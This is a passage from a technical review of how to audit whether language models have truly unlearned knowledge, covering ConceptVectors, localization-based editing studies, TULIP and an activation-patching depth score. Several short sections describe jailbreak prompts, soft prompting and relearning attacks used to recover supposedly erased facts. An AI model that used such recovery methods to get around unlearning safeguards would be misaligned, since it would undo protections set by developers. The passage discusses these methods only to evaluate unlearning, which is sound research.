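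### From activations to weights

An audit of the weights avoids part of this difficulty, because redirecting a model's activations doesn't change what its other weights contain. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConceptVectors, a benchmark for such audits that covers two open models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Each model has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP output vectors per layer, or 352,256 candidates in total.

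Hong and colleagues projected these vectors onto the vocabulary and ranked the vectors in each layer by their average score over all tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V} v\cdot u_w$$

They used this ranking to discard 30% of the vectors. The average is a questionable guide to whether a vector represents a concept, because a vector that strongly raises fifty related words and slightly lowers all the others can have an average of zero. However, most of the selection happened in later steps.

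GPT-4 then scored each remaining vector from 0 to 1 for how clearly its 200 highest-ranked tokens belonged to one specialised topic. The researchers kept vectors with scores above 0.85, checked them by hand and selected those that matched a specific concept. This left 130 vectors in LLaMA and 245 in OLMo. The highest-ranked tokens for one vector in layer 20 of LLaMA included "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "wand", so the researchers assigned it to Harry Potter. Other concepts included Netflix, the Olympic Games and UFOs.

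For each concept, GPT-4 wrote ten simple questions, and the original model's answers became the reference for all later tests. Hong and colleagues scored each new answer with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases the answer shares with the reference. A score of 1 means the model gives the same answer as before, whether or not that answer was correct.

In the last step, they tested whether each vector affected what the model said about its concept. They added random noise to the vector, left the rest of the model unchanged, and asked the model the questions about that concept and five others. They kept the vector only if the score for its own concept fell more than 0.2 below the score for the others. This excluded 19.2% of the LLaMA vectors and 26.5% of the OLMo vectors. The final benchmark has 285 vectors, 105 from LLaMA and 180 from OLMo.

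### Intact vectors and changed answers

To audit an unlearned model, Hong and colleagues compare the top tokens of a concept vector before unlearning, $T$, with those afterwards, $\hat T$. They measure the overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J=\frac{|T\cap \hat T|}{|T\cup \hat T|}$$

If each list has 200 tokens, an overlap of 0.988 means unlearning replaced about one token. The table gives the results for LLaMA. "Noise" means damaging only the concept vector, which requires knowing its location in advance.

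| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept (BLEU) | Answers about other concepts (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| GradDiff | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, aimed at the vector's layer | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
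| MEMIT, max-entropy | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first four methods left the vectors almost unchanged while greatly changing the answers. Hong and colleagues infer that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it, and that testing only behaviour overestimates how well they work.

However, after gradient ascent, the model's answers about unrelated concepts had changed almost as much as its answers about the target. This suggests a general decline in its answers rather than selective suppression of Harry Potter. BLEU also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one in different words. The table is therefore stronger evidence that these methods barely altered the vectors than that they hid the concept.

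The team's measurements of how strongly the vectors respond are better evidence of suppression. For ten concepts in LLaMA, the vector's average activation (the weight $m_i$ in the earlier formula) on questions about the concept was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after GradDiff (about 86% of the original) and 1.42 after DPO (about 57%). Since the vectors had hardly changed, both unlearned models were still adding Harry Potter words to the residual stream when someone asked about Harry Potter.

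Hong and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Most of them raised the activations, which the researchers take as evidence that jailbreaks overcome unlearning by reactivating the vectors. One hand-written prompt raised the average after GradDiff from 2.14 to 3.07. But it also raised the average in the original model, which had no unlearning to overcome, from 2.50 to 3.34, so the increase may have more to do with the prompt than with any suppression. Asking the questions in German lowered the activation in all three models.

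### When the vector and the answers disagree

The rows for gradient ascent and noise show opposite mismatches between the vector and the behaviour. After gradient ascent, nearly all of the vector's top tokens survived, but the answers changed almost completely. Adding noise left only about 22 of the 200 tokens, yet the answers about the concept still scored 0.532. Hong and colleagues explain that other parameters probably encode the concept too, which is plausible because the noise affected one vector out of 352,256.

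The max-entropy version of MEMIT came closest to eliminating the original answers, with a score of 0.036, but still left roughly 179 of the 200 tokens in place. In tests by Patil and colleagues, the logit lens revealed almost nothing after this defence. The defence trains the model to give uniform lens readings, which are computed from activations. MEMIT can change those readings by altering any of about 44,000 vectors in four layers, so it doesn't need to destroy the one vector that the benchmark examines.

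Token overlap therefore can't rank unlearning methods by how much knowledge they remove, because it partly measures where the edit took place. The ordinary version of RMU edits the same layers for every concept and gave an overlap of 0.999. When Hong and colleagues applied RMU to the layer with the concept vector and the two layers before it, the overlap fell to 0.722, but the score for answers about the concept fell only from 0.157 to 0.129.

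Two vocabulary-based audits of RMU also reached nearly opposite results. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the lens on activations suggested that RMU had removed almost everything. In ConceptVectors, the projection of the weights suggests that the ordinary version of RMU removed almost nothing. The two studies used different models and forgotten material, but RMU's design can explain the conflict, because it redirects activations and doesn't need to change any particular MLP vector.

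Hong and colleagues call a change to the concept vector a necessary condition for thorough unlearning. Whether it is necessary depends on the goal. They have a strong case if the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a retain model. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter would presumably have no vector that promotes "Hog" and "wand" together, so an intact one would distinguish the unlearned model from a retain model.

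If the goal is only to make the facts unrecoverable, a surviving vector is weaker evidence of failure. In the toy model, zeroing the lookup layer deletes every player's sport but leaves the extraction layer's weights unchanged, so an auditor who inspected only the extraction layer would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. Similarly, an edit could remove whatever links a school's name to Harry Potter but leave a vector full of words about him that no question about the school activates. To rule this out, the auditor has to check that the vector still responds to the relevant questions, as it did after GradDiff and DPO.

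### What the noise test establishes

The benchmark's main support is its causal validation, which shows that the vectors affect the model's answers as well as projecting to recognisable words. After the researchers added noise to a concept's vector, answers about other concepts still scored 0.947, so the vectors have little effect outside their own topic. When they damaged the vector of a randomly chosen concept instead, answers about the target concept remained nearly unchanged. About three-quarters of the vectors that had passed the token inspection also passed the causal validation, so a vector whose projection shows a clear concept is usually connected to that concept in the model's behaviour.

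The average drop in the final benchmark is less informative because Hong and colleagues kept only vectors for which noise produced a gap of more than 0.2, which guaranteed a large average gap.

The size of the noise raises a further problem. In LLaMA, the damaged vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.194 with the originals. In thousands of dimensions, random noise $\varepsilon$ is almost perpendicular to the vector $v$, so the similarity gives their relative lengths:

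$$\frac{\|\varepsilon\|}{\|v\|}\approx\frac{\sqrt{1-0.194^2}}{0.194}\approx 5.1$$

The noise was about five times as long as the vector. Whenever a question activated the vector, the model lost the original vector and also added a large random one to the residual stream. This could ruin an answer even if the original vector had contributed nothing to it.

The damaged model's answers fit this explanation. It wrote "Harry Pot R P" and similar fragments when asked which school Harry Potter attends, and it repeated the letter R dozens of times when asked about the three Deathly Hallows. A model that had only lost a fact would more likely name the wrong school. Setting the vector to zero would be a cleaner test, because it would remove the vector's contribution without adding anything.

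The same problem affects the evidence on jailbreaks. For the ten selected concepts in LLaMA, the noise method could keep answers about the target concept at a score of 0.05 or lower under jailbreak prompts, while answers about other concepts scored 0.7 to 0.8. Most other methods left the target much easier to recover when they preserved other concepts that well. Hong and colleagues conclude that erasing the vector makes unlearning more robust. But if jailbreaks increase a vector's activation, they also make a damaged vector add more noise, so the prompts may have failed partly because they made the disruption worse.

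In a second comparison, the team varied the strength of both MEMIT and the noise method, and found that jailbreaks usually recovered less when an edit had changed more of the vector's top tokens. One would expect this if the vectors hold knowledge that jailbreaks exploit. However, a stronger edit also does more damage to everything else it touches. To isolate the vector's role, one would have to compare edits that do equal damage elsewhere but change the vector by different amounts.

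An earlier version of the work, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), suggests that changing even one vector can have wide effects. Hong, Yu and colleagues added noise to the vector and then trained it further with gradient ascent. Compared with noise alone, this slightly lowered the target concept's score in LLaMA, to 0.462, but it lowered the score for other concepts from 0.947 to 0.534. The extra training removed most of the selectivity that had made the vector look like a store of one concept.

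### Which weights the search leaves out

The 285 vectors make up about 0.04% of the 704,512 candidates in the two models. The selection was necessary for a benchmark with clear concepts, but it included a vector only if its projection showed recognisable words, which is the property the audit later measures. The benchmark therefore favours weights that promote words at the output. Weights that identify a subject or look up its attributes may have no such projection, in which case the benchmark does not measure whether a method changes them.

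Searching only the middle and upper layers adds to this bias. Hong and colleagues took vectors only from layers 12 to 27 in LLaMA and 8 to 28 in OLMo because they found that vectors in earlier layers tended to represent general topics, such as Italian culture, or grammatical patterns, such as plural verbs. But they identified what the early vectors represent by projecting them onto the vocabulary, which is least reliable in early layers. A similar search would exclude the lookup MLPs in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia and probably most of Yu and Ananiadou's query neurons.

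The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark omits concepts without a clear vector, that attention weights may also store facts, and that models often spread a concept over many overlapping directions. They reply that they deliberately chose cases that any effective method must handle, in which the knowledge is localised, easy to find and important for the model's answers. A method that fails on these cases is unlikely to do better on knowledge that is harder to find.

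This is a good defence of the benchmark as a source of warnings. A developer who claims to have erased Harry Potter should be able to explain why a vector full of his vocabulary is intact and still responds to questions about him. The defence works less well for comparing methods, because it assumes that a method should first change the weights that are easiest to find. This gives an advantage to methods that target the legible vectors, even though removing the lookup in the early layers might make the facts much harder to recover while leaving the later vectors intact. In 2024, Hong and colleagues themselves described damaging the known vector as effectively an upper bound on what any method could achieve on the benchmark.

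It's also unclear how well the results apply to the material people most often want removed. Hong and colleagues chose common concepts and note that models may store rarer knowledge in subtler ways. Harry Potter appears in a vast amount of text and has a distinctive vocabulary, so it isn't surprising that a model has a vector for him. A private person's home address may appear only a few times and consists of ordinary names and numbers. An auditor may find no concept vector for it even before unlearning, and then the absence of one afterward wouldn't be evidence that the address was removed.

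## Does it matter whether an edit targets the lookup or the output?

A natural plan for removing a fact is to find the weights that store it and change those. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a fact is makes it easier to edit. They located facts with causal tracing, a common form of output tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the subject's token embeddings, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the undisturbed outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned:

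$$T=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A value of 1 means restoring those layers brought the answer back completely. The team calculated $T$ for 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at layers with a high $T$. The correlation between $T$ and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing methods could still replace them somewhere between layers 4 and 9.

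The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing had hardly any variation left to explain, because ROME moved the new answer at least 96% of the way to certainty at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and ordinary finetuning, whose success varied more, and five versions of the task. One version, fact erasure, only made the true answer improbable, which is close to what many unlearning methods do. Across all these methods and tasks, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

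Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit that succeeds by their measure, the model's output, is little evidence that the old association is gone from the weights.

### Three sets of weights to train

Guo and colleagues (ICML 2025) accepted that edits in many places in a model can change its output, and tested which of those edits still hold when someone asks about a fact in another format, retrains the model or reads its activations. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

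Every edit used the same kind of training, with three losses added together:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{edit}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}$$

$L_{\text{edit}}$ rewards the new, false answer, $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves the other facts in the dataset, and $L_{\text{text}}$ preserves the prediction of general text. What differed was which weights the training could change:

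- In lookup edits, only the MLPs that seemed to add attributes to the subject.
- In output-traced edits, only the components with the largest effects on the output, according to causal tracing or attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching.
- In unconfined edits, all the weights.

As further baselines, the researchers trained all the MLPs, a random selection of MLPs, or a random selection of components. The lookup, output-traced and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters, so differences between them can't come from one having more weights to adjust.

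In the main sports task, the team changed the sport of each of 16 or 64 of the athletes to one of the other two. In another task, they reassigned every player of one sport to golf. On CounterFact, they replaced 16 or 64 facts at once, or 64 in four batches of 16.

### How they found the lookup layers

For sports, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer's activations and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, close to the range that Google DeepMind's team had found in Pythia. Guo and colleagues then edited the MLPs in those layers. They also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how readable the sport was, but did not edit them because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLPs.

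CounterFact answers are too varied for a probe with a few fixed classes. The team instead used path patching, which replaces the signal along one route between two components and leaves the other routes alone. They measured its effect on the difference between the logits of the correct answer and an incorrect one:

1. They patched the direct route from each attention head and MLP to the output. Components with a large effect had to be turning information into an answer, so the team called them the extraction mechanism.
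2. They patched the routes from each MLP to that mechanism, and selected the MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

This procedure finds MLPs that affect the answer through the extraction mechanism, but it doesn't show what those MLPs supply to the mechanism. An MLP that helps combine the tokens of a name could pass the test without adding any attribute of the person.

### What happened to the edited facts

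All the localisations did about equally well on the training prompt, as the results from Hase and colleagues would suggest. They differed on multiple-choice prompts, which gave some worked examples and offered football, baseball, basketball and golf as answers. For the selected athletes, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree. They led the model to choose the new sport more often than any other localisation did, by a margin of more than 40%. Lookup edits also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact, with slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

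The relearning test measured whether retraining on some of the old facts would bring back the others. The team split the athletes whose facts had been edited into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half and tested it on the other. After output-traced edits, up to 63% of the forgotten answers returned, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

Guessing at random among the three sports would score about 33%, so the 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of the facts survived. The lookup-edited models probably scored below 33% because they had learned specific wrong answers and still gave them. The 63% is more informative because it is well above what guessing would produce. However, the samples were small. With 16 edited athletes, the test half contained only eight.

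Finally, the researchers trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied the probes to athletes whose sports they had edited. After output-traced edits, the probes still identified the old sport almost perfectly in early layers. After lookup edits, they identified it much less often, and the rate at which they identified the new sport rose from layer to layer to about 100%.

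The comparison with unconfined edits is less favourable to the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues tested all of these options in the run where they tried to make the model unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows the share of these players for whom the model still chose basketball, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
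|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

If a model without the information should score about 25%, training all the MLPs came closest to that score, and training all the weights came closer than training the lookup MLPs. Lookup edits have a small advantage on MMLU, but the large gap in the table is between output tracing and the other methods that unlearned the original prompt. One could avoid the worst results without locating the lookup, by not restricting training to output-traced components.

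### Which results survive the objections

The probe result is partly circular because Guo and colleagues chose the sports layers based on where probes improved, then used probes to measure the effect of editing them. They used different athletes for the final test, so the probes can't have memorised the answers. But training the layers that make a sport readable to a probe is still very likely to change the probe's results.

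The high probe scores after output-traced edits were also predictable. An edit to a late layer cannot change activations in earlier layers, and attribution patching gave its highest MLP scores to later layers in all three models. The old sport was therefore bound to remain readable in early layers unless the edit also changed early components. This makes the result less of a discovery, but the weights in those models do still compute the old sport. The multiple-choice and relearning results don't rely on probes, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

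On CounterFact, the team used path patching to find the lookup layers. They describe output tracing as measuring only effects on the output, and contrast it with methods that look at intermediate steps. But path patching also measures effects on logits, and only restricts the route those effects take. The CounterFact results are therefore good evidence that editing MLPs upstream of the extraction mechanism helps, but weaker evidence that those MLPs store the facts. This objection doesn't apply to the sports results, because the team chose those layers using probes, without reference to the output.

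The contrast between lookup edits and causal tracing is also less clear than the labels suggest. For 16 CounterFact facts, the components selected by causal tracing contained 36.4% of the lookup parameters and only 30% of the extraction parameters. Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they set about six million weights to zero instead of retraining them, and checked where those weights were. Using causal tracing, they zeroed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs, 0.13% in the lookup MLPs and 0.11% in the extraction heads. The claim that output tracing mainly targets extraction has much better support for attribution patching, with which they zeroed 0.60% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.12% in the lookup MLPs. Lookup edits were still more robust in multiple choice in this experiment, where the edits compared were the same size, so edit size does not explain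 their advantage there.

Relearning was informative only for the selected athletes. When Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, every edited model inevitably relearned the old answer completely, because retraining on half the players teaches the model that the answer is "basketball". On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test hardly separated the localisations. Even for the selected athletes, Guo and colleagues describe the unconfined and random baselines as competitive with lookup edits. These baselines were also competitive on the probes for Gemma-2-9B.

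The table summarises how the main results stand.

| Result | Judged without probes | Layers chosen without tracing logits | Clear advantage over unconfined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, selected athletes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relearning, selected athletes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probes, selected athletes | No | Yes | In two of three models |
| Multiple choice, CounterFact | Yes | No | Yes |

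Only the multiple-choice result for selected athletes meets every criterion. It fits the two-stage account of recall well, since the lookup layers would supply the sport to both formats. But the test measures whether a new association carries over, which isn't quite the same as whether the old one is gone. An edit could make the "football" association strong enough to mask a "basketball" association that is still there.

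The researchers also tried to recover the old answers with soft prompting, which optimises a few artificial embeddings at the end of the prompt. It recovered little in most settings. On Gemma-2-9B, it restored the true sport for more than 60% of the held-out athletes after output-traced edits, but for less than 40% after lookup edits, unconfined edits and edits to all MLPs. Output tracing again did badly, and lookup edits were not clearly better than the other two kinds.

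The comparison was between places to edit, so none of this tests the logit lens. After an edit confined to late layers, the lens would reveal a surviving "basketball" in the earlier layers only if it could already read the word there before the edit.

### Facts planted in known weights

A direct test of localisation needs facts whose position is known in advance. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, created such facts with TOFU, a dataset of fictitious authors. They first tested three existing methods for locating knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. Each method ranked the MLPs' output vectors by how relevant they seemed to the authors in the forget set. The team then trained the top 10% with NPO. In both models, training a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting and retention.

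That could simply mean that the three methods were bad at finding the facts. To exclude this explanation, Lee and colleagues decided for themselves where the facts would go:

1. They finetuned a model on the retain set, training all its weights. This gave them a retain model.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP output vectors, and taught the model the forget set by training only those vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

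Training the same vectors corresponds to what the field calls perfect localisation. The team compared the two choices across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, for a total of 16 comparisons. The measures were forget quality when the model had lost 5% of its general utility, and the balance between forgetting and retention throughout unlearning. Training the right vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, and no difference was statistically significant (the smallest $p$-value was 0.31).

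The experiment had only five runs per setting, so it could have missed a modest advantage. With NPO on Llama, for instance, forget quality (closer to zero is better) averaged −8.56 for the right vectors and −9.45 for the others, but the standard deviations were 1.39 and 1.91. A large and general benefit from perfect localisation still seems unlikely.

Lee and colleagues considered whether output-based training was to blame, since it doesn't specify what the weights should become. They trained the model to reproduce the retain model's MLP outputs at every layer. Training the wrong vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as training the right ones. They conclude that unlearning may not depend on changing a unique set of parameters.

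The two studies varied different things, so this result need not contradict Guo and colleagues' finding, though it appears to. Lee and colleagues compared the right vectors with the wrong ones. They drew both sets at random from the entire model, so each included early and late layers in similar proportions. Their experiment therefore doesn't compare lookup with extraction or test whether early layers are a better place to edit than late ones. It also covers only MLPs, and facts learned through 10% of the output vectors may be stored differently from facts learned in ordinary training.

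When the team trained the wrong vectors, the planted ones kept the exact values they had after the model learned the forget set, so every change that had taught the model about those authors was still in its weights. Yet the measures of forgetting couldn't distinguish this model from one whose planted vectors had changed. Anyone who undid the training on the other 10% of vectors would recover all the facts. The two models would be a good test for a logit lens, a probe or a relearning attack, because the experimenter knows which one still has its original storage.

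### Using the logit lens to choose the layer

The methods so far chose one set of weights for all the facts in a task. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the logit lens to choose the layer for each input. It starts from an experiment with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all the TOFU authors and a retain model, called the oracle, trained without 5% of them.

They ran both models on a question from the forget set and, after a given layer, replaced the retain model's vector at the final position with the original model's vector from the same layer and position. The retain model then ran its remaining layers. Without the replacement, it predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many words in an answer follow from the question or from grammar. With it, the retain model predicted 100% correctly.

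The 100% result is unsurprising on its own, because a vector transplanted after the last layer already contains the finished prediction and the retain model only has to apply its unembedding. More usefully, the transplant often works at earlier layers, and the layer from which it works varies widely between inputs. Unlike the receiving model in Patchscopes, the retain model can't supply the fact itself, because it was never trained on data about these authors.

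Kim and colleagues call the process up to that layer formation and the rest readout. Let $r_k$ be the retain model's top token after a transplant at layer $k$, and $t$ the correct token. The boundary is the earliest layer from which the transplant always succeeds. Without a retain model, they estimate it with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which $t$ always ranks first:

$$\ell^{*}=\min\{l:\ r_k=t\ \text{ for all } k\ge l\},\qquad \hat\ell=\min\{l:\ \arg\max_v \tilde z_v^{\,k}=t\ \text{ for all } k\ge l\}$$

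This boundary falls later than the one between fact lookup and attribute extraction. Lookup takes place largely at the subject's tokens, while Kim and colleagues transplant only the vector at the final position. A transplant can succeed only after attention heads have brought the relevant information to that position. Formation therefore includes the lookup and at least the part of extraction that moves the attribute.

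The toy model shows why the true boundary $\ell^{*}$ and the logit lens's estimate $\hat\ell$ can differ. After lookup, a basketball player's vector is (0, 0, 2). A retain model that never learned about this player can still turn the transplanted vector into "basketball", because it has the extraction layer it needs for other players. The true boundary therefore comes directly after lookup. The logit lens doesn't rank "basketball" first until after extraction, so its estimate is one layer too late. In a real model, the distance between the two boundaries would be the number of layers in which the final position contains a usable answer that the lens can't read.

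To check the estimate, Kim and colleagues sorted the original model's vectors into two groups, those before the true boundary and those at or after it. They scored each vector by the correct token's logit under three lenses and calculated each lens's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vector from the later group scores higher than one from the earlier group. The logit lens separated the groups best, ahead of the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the logit lens is the best possible estimator.

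This supports using the lens to rank layers, but it doesn't show how far $\hat\ell$ is from $\ell^{*}$. A lens could separate the two groups fairly well and still place every boundary two or three layers late. The correct token's logit also tends to rise towards the end of the model, so ranking vectors by layer number alone would be a useful baseline.

Kim and colleagues suspect that the other two lenses did worse because they predict the token before the model has finished forming it. If so, their weakness in this test would be an advantage in an audit, which aims to detect a fact as early as possible. A lens that detects the answer only once it is ready for output is good for marking the start of readout, but it misses earlier forms of the fact.

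To unlearn an answer, TULIP then trains the model to make its vector at the estimated boundary perpendicular to the unembedding vector of the correct token. The loss is the squared cosine between them:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\cos^2\!\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_n^{\hat\ell}),\,u_t\big)$$

Training on this loss changes only the layers up to the boundary. A second loss keeps the activations for retained material close to their original values in every layer.

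On the 5% split of TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B reached a forget quality of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best of the other methods, 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. Forget quality is the $p$-value from a comparison with the retain model, so a high value means there was little detectable difference between the unlearned model and the retain model. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the unlearned model gave the same wrong name as the retain model, Anaya Jehangir, while several other methods still produced the correct name.

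The method also had some success when the test format differed from the training format. Kim and colleagues trained a model to forget documents on biosecurity, then tested it on independently written multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, compared with 45.2% after RMU. Guessing would give 25%.

Moving the loss to layers earlier or later than the estimated boundary made forgetting less effective. The result for earlier layers bears on what the lens can miss. Making a vector perpendicular to the answer's unembedding direction should stop the answer if the information already lies along that direction. Kim and colleagues think earlier intervention fails because this alignment doesn't exist yet and later layers can still produce it. The information may be in the vector in another form, as in the toy model, or an attention head may not yet have moved it from the author's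 name. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but in either case the model can still produce the answer after the answer's direction is removed from an early vector.

For the same reason, TULIP's good results don't show that it removes the lookup. The model can satisfy the loss either by no longer looking up the author's attributes or by no longer moving them to the final position and turning them into words. The loss on retained material discourages general damage to extraction, since the model also uses it for other authors, but it wouldn't prevent a narrow change that affects only the forgotten authors.

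One result suggests that at least some of the changes are shallow. When the team rounded the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30. They attribute the drop to an update in a single direction that is too small to survive coarse rounding. Rounding can't teach a model anything about a fictitious author, so if it restored any answers, the weights must still have held them. But the drop doesn't prove that answers came back, because rounding could have moved the model away from the retain model in some other way.

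## Do causal tests agree with the logit lens about what was erased?

Kim and colleagues transplanted vectors from the original model into a retain model to find the layer at which an answer is complete. An auditor can test an unlearned model by transplanting in the opposite direction. The auditor runs it on a question about the forgotten material, puts its vectors into the original model, and checks whether the original can still produce the answer. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this test into a metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, and compares it with the logit lens on the same models.

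### Patching between models

Activation patching normally uses one model and two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The second prompt can be hard to choose. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies models trained on contradictory biographies, notes that the model may recall nothing if the second prompt is about an unknown person, and may confuse the person with the target if the two are similar. Patching between two models avoids this problem because both receive the same prompt.

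For each TOFU question, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 split the answer into an opening, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and the fact itself, such as "Historical Fiction". They feed the question and the correct answer into the original model and record the log probability $s_t$ of each of the $T$ tokens in the fact. Then they overwrite the residual stream after layer $l$, at the positions that predict those tokens, and let the remaining layers run. They do this once with vectors from the retain model and once with vectors from the unlearned model, and measure the average loss each time:

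$$\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t-s_{t,l}^{\text{ret}}\big),\qquad \Delta_l^{\text{unl}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t-s_{t,l}^{\text{unl}}\big)$$

Layers where the retain model's vectors cost 0.05 or less don't count. For each of the others, the share erased is the second loss divided by the first, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score for the question is an average of these shares, weighted by the first loss:

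$$E_l=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\,E_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's vectors work as well in the original model as its own vectors do, and a score of 1 means that they work no better there than vectors from a model that was never trained on the author. A model's overall score is the average over all questions.

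In one of the paper's examples, the retain model's vectors at layer 13 lower the log probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.299, so the share erased is 0.299/1.299 = 0.230. On (geometric) average, the retain model's vectors reduce each token's probability to about 27% of its original value, and the unlearned model's reduce it to about 74%.

The original model knows the fact, so it may complete the answer by itself. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier patching experiments for this reason. The patch leaves the question's own positions unchanged, and later attention heads can still fetch the author's attributes from there. The retain model's vectors serve as a baseline because the original model can use those attributes in the same way when they are patched in. If patching in the retain model's vectors lowers the answer's probability much more than patching in the unlearned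 model's, the unlearned model's vectors must contain something the retain model's lack.

A separately trained retain model might also represent everything a little differently, so its vectors would do badly in the original model even for facts both know. Lee and colleagues found evidence against this when they scored models of three sizes that had seen only some of the forget-set authors. In the 1-billion-parameter version, a model trained without half of these authors scored 0.496, and one trained without a tenth scored 0.153. If the unseen authors scored about 1, those the second model had seen averaged only about 0.06. The mismatch between ordinarily finetuned models therefore seems small.

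### How well the lens does on average

Lee and colleagues built their logit-lens measure the same way as their causal measure, with the same threshold and the same kind of weighting. It applies the original model's final rescaling and unembedding to the vectors of all three models and compares the log probabilities of the correct answer. The two measures therefore differ mainly in whether the original model's later layers process the vector before that final step. This lens is stronger than the ones in most audits because it uses a retain model as its baseline and doesn't require the answer to reach the top ten.

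They compared 20 measures on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, extending the OpenUnlearning framework. To test faithfulness, they took 30 models trained on data that included the forget set and 30 trained without it, and calculated how often each measure correctly ranks a pair made up of one model from each group. The depth score's 0.971 means about 26 of the 900 possible pairs are misranked, and the lens's 0.927 means about 66 are.

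For robustness, they used 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. They rounded the weights to 4 bits, or retrained the model on the forget set for one epoch. If $m$ is a measure's value before rounding and $m'$ its value afterwards, and $c$ is the change that retraining causes, the two stability scores are

$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|},\qquad R=1-\frac{|c_{\text{unl}}-c_{\text{ret}}|}{|c_{\text{unl}}|+|c_{\text{ret}}|}$$

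The second formula compares the unlearned model with a retain model that gets the same training. If a measure had failed to detect facts that survived unlearning, its value would rise more in the unlearned model, which only has to recover those facts, than in the retain model, which has to learn them. Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

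| Measure | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Logit lens | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Extraction strength | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| Fisher information | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| Truth ratio | 0.542 | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| ROUGE | 0.456 | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| CKA | 0.051 | 0.648 | 0.026 |

The logit lens came second of the 20, well ahead of the other two measures of the model's internals. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how two models arrange the same inputs, and even brief retraining changes that arrangement. Fisher information measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and rounding changes that sensitivity. Unlike the lens, neither depends directly on whether a vector contains the answer. On average, the lens is informative about what a model has learned. The depth score also agrees fairly well with the vocabulary-based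 audit by Song and colleagues, with a correlation of −0.72 between erasure on one measure and access on the other.

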